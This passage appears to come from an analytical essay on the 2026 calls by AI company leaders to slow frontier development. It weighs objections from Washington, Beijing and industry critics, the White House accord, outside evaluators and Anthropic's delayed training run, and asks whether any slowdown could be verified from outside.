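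Altman and Musk may not have endorsed the same thing. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures have significant costs. He also promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that only withheld releases could still build its next model at full speed, so it would be racing by Amodei's definition.

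The same day, Fortune published an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision has some value as a signal because a share sale can raise a great deal of money and public shareholders might have pressed for faster growth. But rivals could see only that no sale took place. A company worried about its finances or the market could have given the same explanation, and a private company can race as hard as a public one. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

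### Objections in Washington, Beijing and the industry

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Trump's remark is about the reward for winning the AI race, and if he believes it, more evidence of danger might not move him much. His administration had long favoured light regulation, hoping to keep America ahead of China.

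David Sacks, Trump's former adviser, stressed that adversaries without the same qualms would catch up if American labs slowed down. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have the government write rules that favour them. The dare isn't a fair test of sincerity, because a developer with stag-hunt preferences would refuse to slow down alone, and so would one that was only pretending to want a slowdown.

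Chinese objections mirrored the American ones. The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", in the translation Alberto quotes. It also accused the Americans of trying to shut China out of AI governance.

There was some basis for this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States. Beijing could see a call to slow down on those terms as a request to stay behind. In the two-developer model, developers that both hold get equal payoffs, which Amodei was not offering China. Still, during a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps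 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Critics in the industry worried about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of labs in one country would set the standards and the pace of development, protected by a waiver from antitrust law. After Amodei's second essay in November, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but had not discussed aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam expected the leading companies to shape the rules and then shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

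Others suspected the calls were a sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf therefore does not want the industry to police itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says companies have been describing their products as too dangerous since 2019, and that the only new thing in November was Anthropic's stock-market listing.

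Share prices don't settle whether the calls to slow down were a sales pitch. AI stocks fell in the week after the September essay, as Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, which would be surprising if the essay were a sales pitch. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the November delay made headlines, but funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that day anyway.

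A leader can also gain from a joint slowdown without any hype, because slowing everyone down tends to preserve the ranking, so the leader's call is weaker evidence of fear. This motive doesn't explain why three companies that wanted to overtake Anthropic, or keep up with it, endorsed the call within nine hours.

### What the companies had adopted by early December

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and several others attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though no court can enforce it.

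The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check the monitoring, and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. The terms do not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

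The companies and governments had taken several other steps by then, but they had not agreed on any limit on pace.

| Measure | Who took it | Direct effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic, OpenAI | None |
| Controls and audits under the White House accord | Six companies | None |
| Hotline for AI incidents | The United States and China | None |
| No use of a new frontier model to build the next one for 14 days, except for safety work | Anthropic | Small |
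| General release of new frontier models on hold until the company gets better at spotting misuse | Anthropic | None on research |
| Next pretraining run put off from November to January | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

Evaluators received less access than originally promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but finds that neither has given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

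Of the measures in the table, Anthropic's training delay comes closest to holding. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up almost half of a three-month lead. He said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

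The critic at Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know whether the delay was real, since outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on 26 October in the document it filed before selling shares. The critic acknowledges that lying to investors in such a document can lead to legal penalties, so the filing is better evidence than the essay. Anthropic probably did postpone something, but rivals still have to take the company's word for the dates.

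The 14-day rule is much less demanding. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, the rule would keep each model out of capabilities research for about 12% of the time before the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would be half to three-quarters of that time. Anthropic has therefore adopted the short restriction itself and left the longer one to a law that would also bind its rivals. Its staff also decide which work is exempt as safety research.

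### Why outsiders cannot tell whether development slowed

Judging by new products, nobody slowed down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models during the autumn, the last on 18 November. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of that month.

Release dates can be misleading evidence of whether labs have slowed down, as happened after the 2023 letter. Google was training Gemini during the six months that the signers had wanted for a pause, and it announced the largest version that December. But no company released a model clearly more powerful than GPT-4 in those six months, so the labs appeared to have done as the letter asked.

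Release dates reflect decisions that companies made months earlier. If a model takes seven months from the start of pretraining to release, one that came out in mid-November 2026 would have started training in April, before the Hugging Face break-in. If the company then delayed its next run from mid-November to the beginning of January, the release would slip from mid-June to the end of July, and outsiders would not know that the company had planned for June. A developer can also release small improvements every few weeks while delaying its big training runs, or release nothing while training at full speed.

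Growth in computing power responds even more slowly. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. The letter evidently did not end this trend, but a six-month pause would barely change a trend fitted to 14 years of data. In September 2026 Martin cited a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027. Companies order chips and buildings well in advance, so their computing power would keep growing for a while even if they had signed a strict limit that month. They can also use additional chips to serve customers or monitor their models.

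Even better measurements would not show how fast capabilities would have improved without the calls for restraint. Suppose they would have improved twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as in the spring, and the calls reduced that rate by a quarter. Progress would still have been one and a half times as fast as in the spring, and it would have looked as if nobody had listened. This is a practical concern because Amodei thought that progress was speeding up that year.

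It is also easy to give the public calls too much credit for the pauses of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had their own reasons to pause, and might have slowed down even if nobody had written an essay. Nobody can know what they would have done that autumn after the break-in if there had been no calls.

### Whether the calls made a difference

The record supports the sceptical reading that the calls did not change the speed of development, at least for the developers as a group. The labs ignored the 2023 request. Eleven weeks after the September 2026 endorsements, the four companies had not named a common limit, a date or a trigger. Even Anthropic's delay started from its own worries about security and alignment, and no rival appears to have matched it. In September Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Google kept releasing models.

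This reading goes too far if it means that no developer slowed down. In 2026, developers stopped or delayed several training runs, at some cost. Most of these decisions followed accidents, so it is hard to credit the calls for them. But Anthropic might not have put off a large run just before its share offering if its chief executive had not said publicly that everyone should slow down.

A more hopeful reading is that the calls made later commitments possible. The best evidence is the spread of outside evaluators. On 12 September Amodei promised to admit them, and Altman did the same within hours. Seventeen days later, the heads of Google, Meta and Musk's company also accepted some form of outside audit. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' July statement and linked to it, so the statement at least gave him a slogan people already knew. Musk went from conspicuous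 silence to public agreement in an hour, which would have been much harder had he been the first to speak.

The case for the 2023 letter is weaker. Tegmark said it had more effect than he expected, because politicians began to take the subject seriously. Before the end of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies on when they would stop development, and OpenAI's policy led to a pause in the summer of 2026. But it isn't clear that the letter influenced those policies. Amodei's opinion of the letter suggests that it did not persuade him, and he said he was persuaded by the models instead.

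After September the companies mostly took precautions that required little sacrifice and avoided those that required more, as the Magdeburg students had. The easier precautions still have some value, because the evaluators could check a pause if Anthropic and OpenAI ever agreed on one. So far neither company has announced that it would pause if the evaluators confirmed that the other had paused.

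Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei opposes a pause partly because China might not join and partly because of the benefits of AI. If the first reason is decisive, he may be in a stag hunt, and evidence about whether China would join could change his choice. If the benefits alone would keep him developing AI, assurances from rivals would not get him to stop, though they might get him to slow down.

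Anthropic's delayed training run will soon provide a small piece of evidence. In January 2027 the company will either start the run or extend the delay, and METR's staff inside the company should be able to tell which. If Anthropic extends the delay and they can say so publicly at the time, OpenAI and Google will be able to see that a rival is still holding back.
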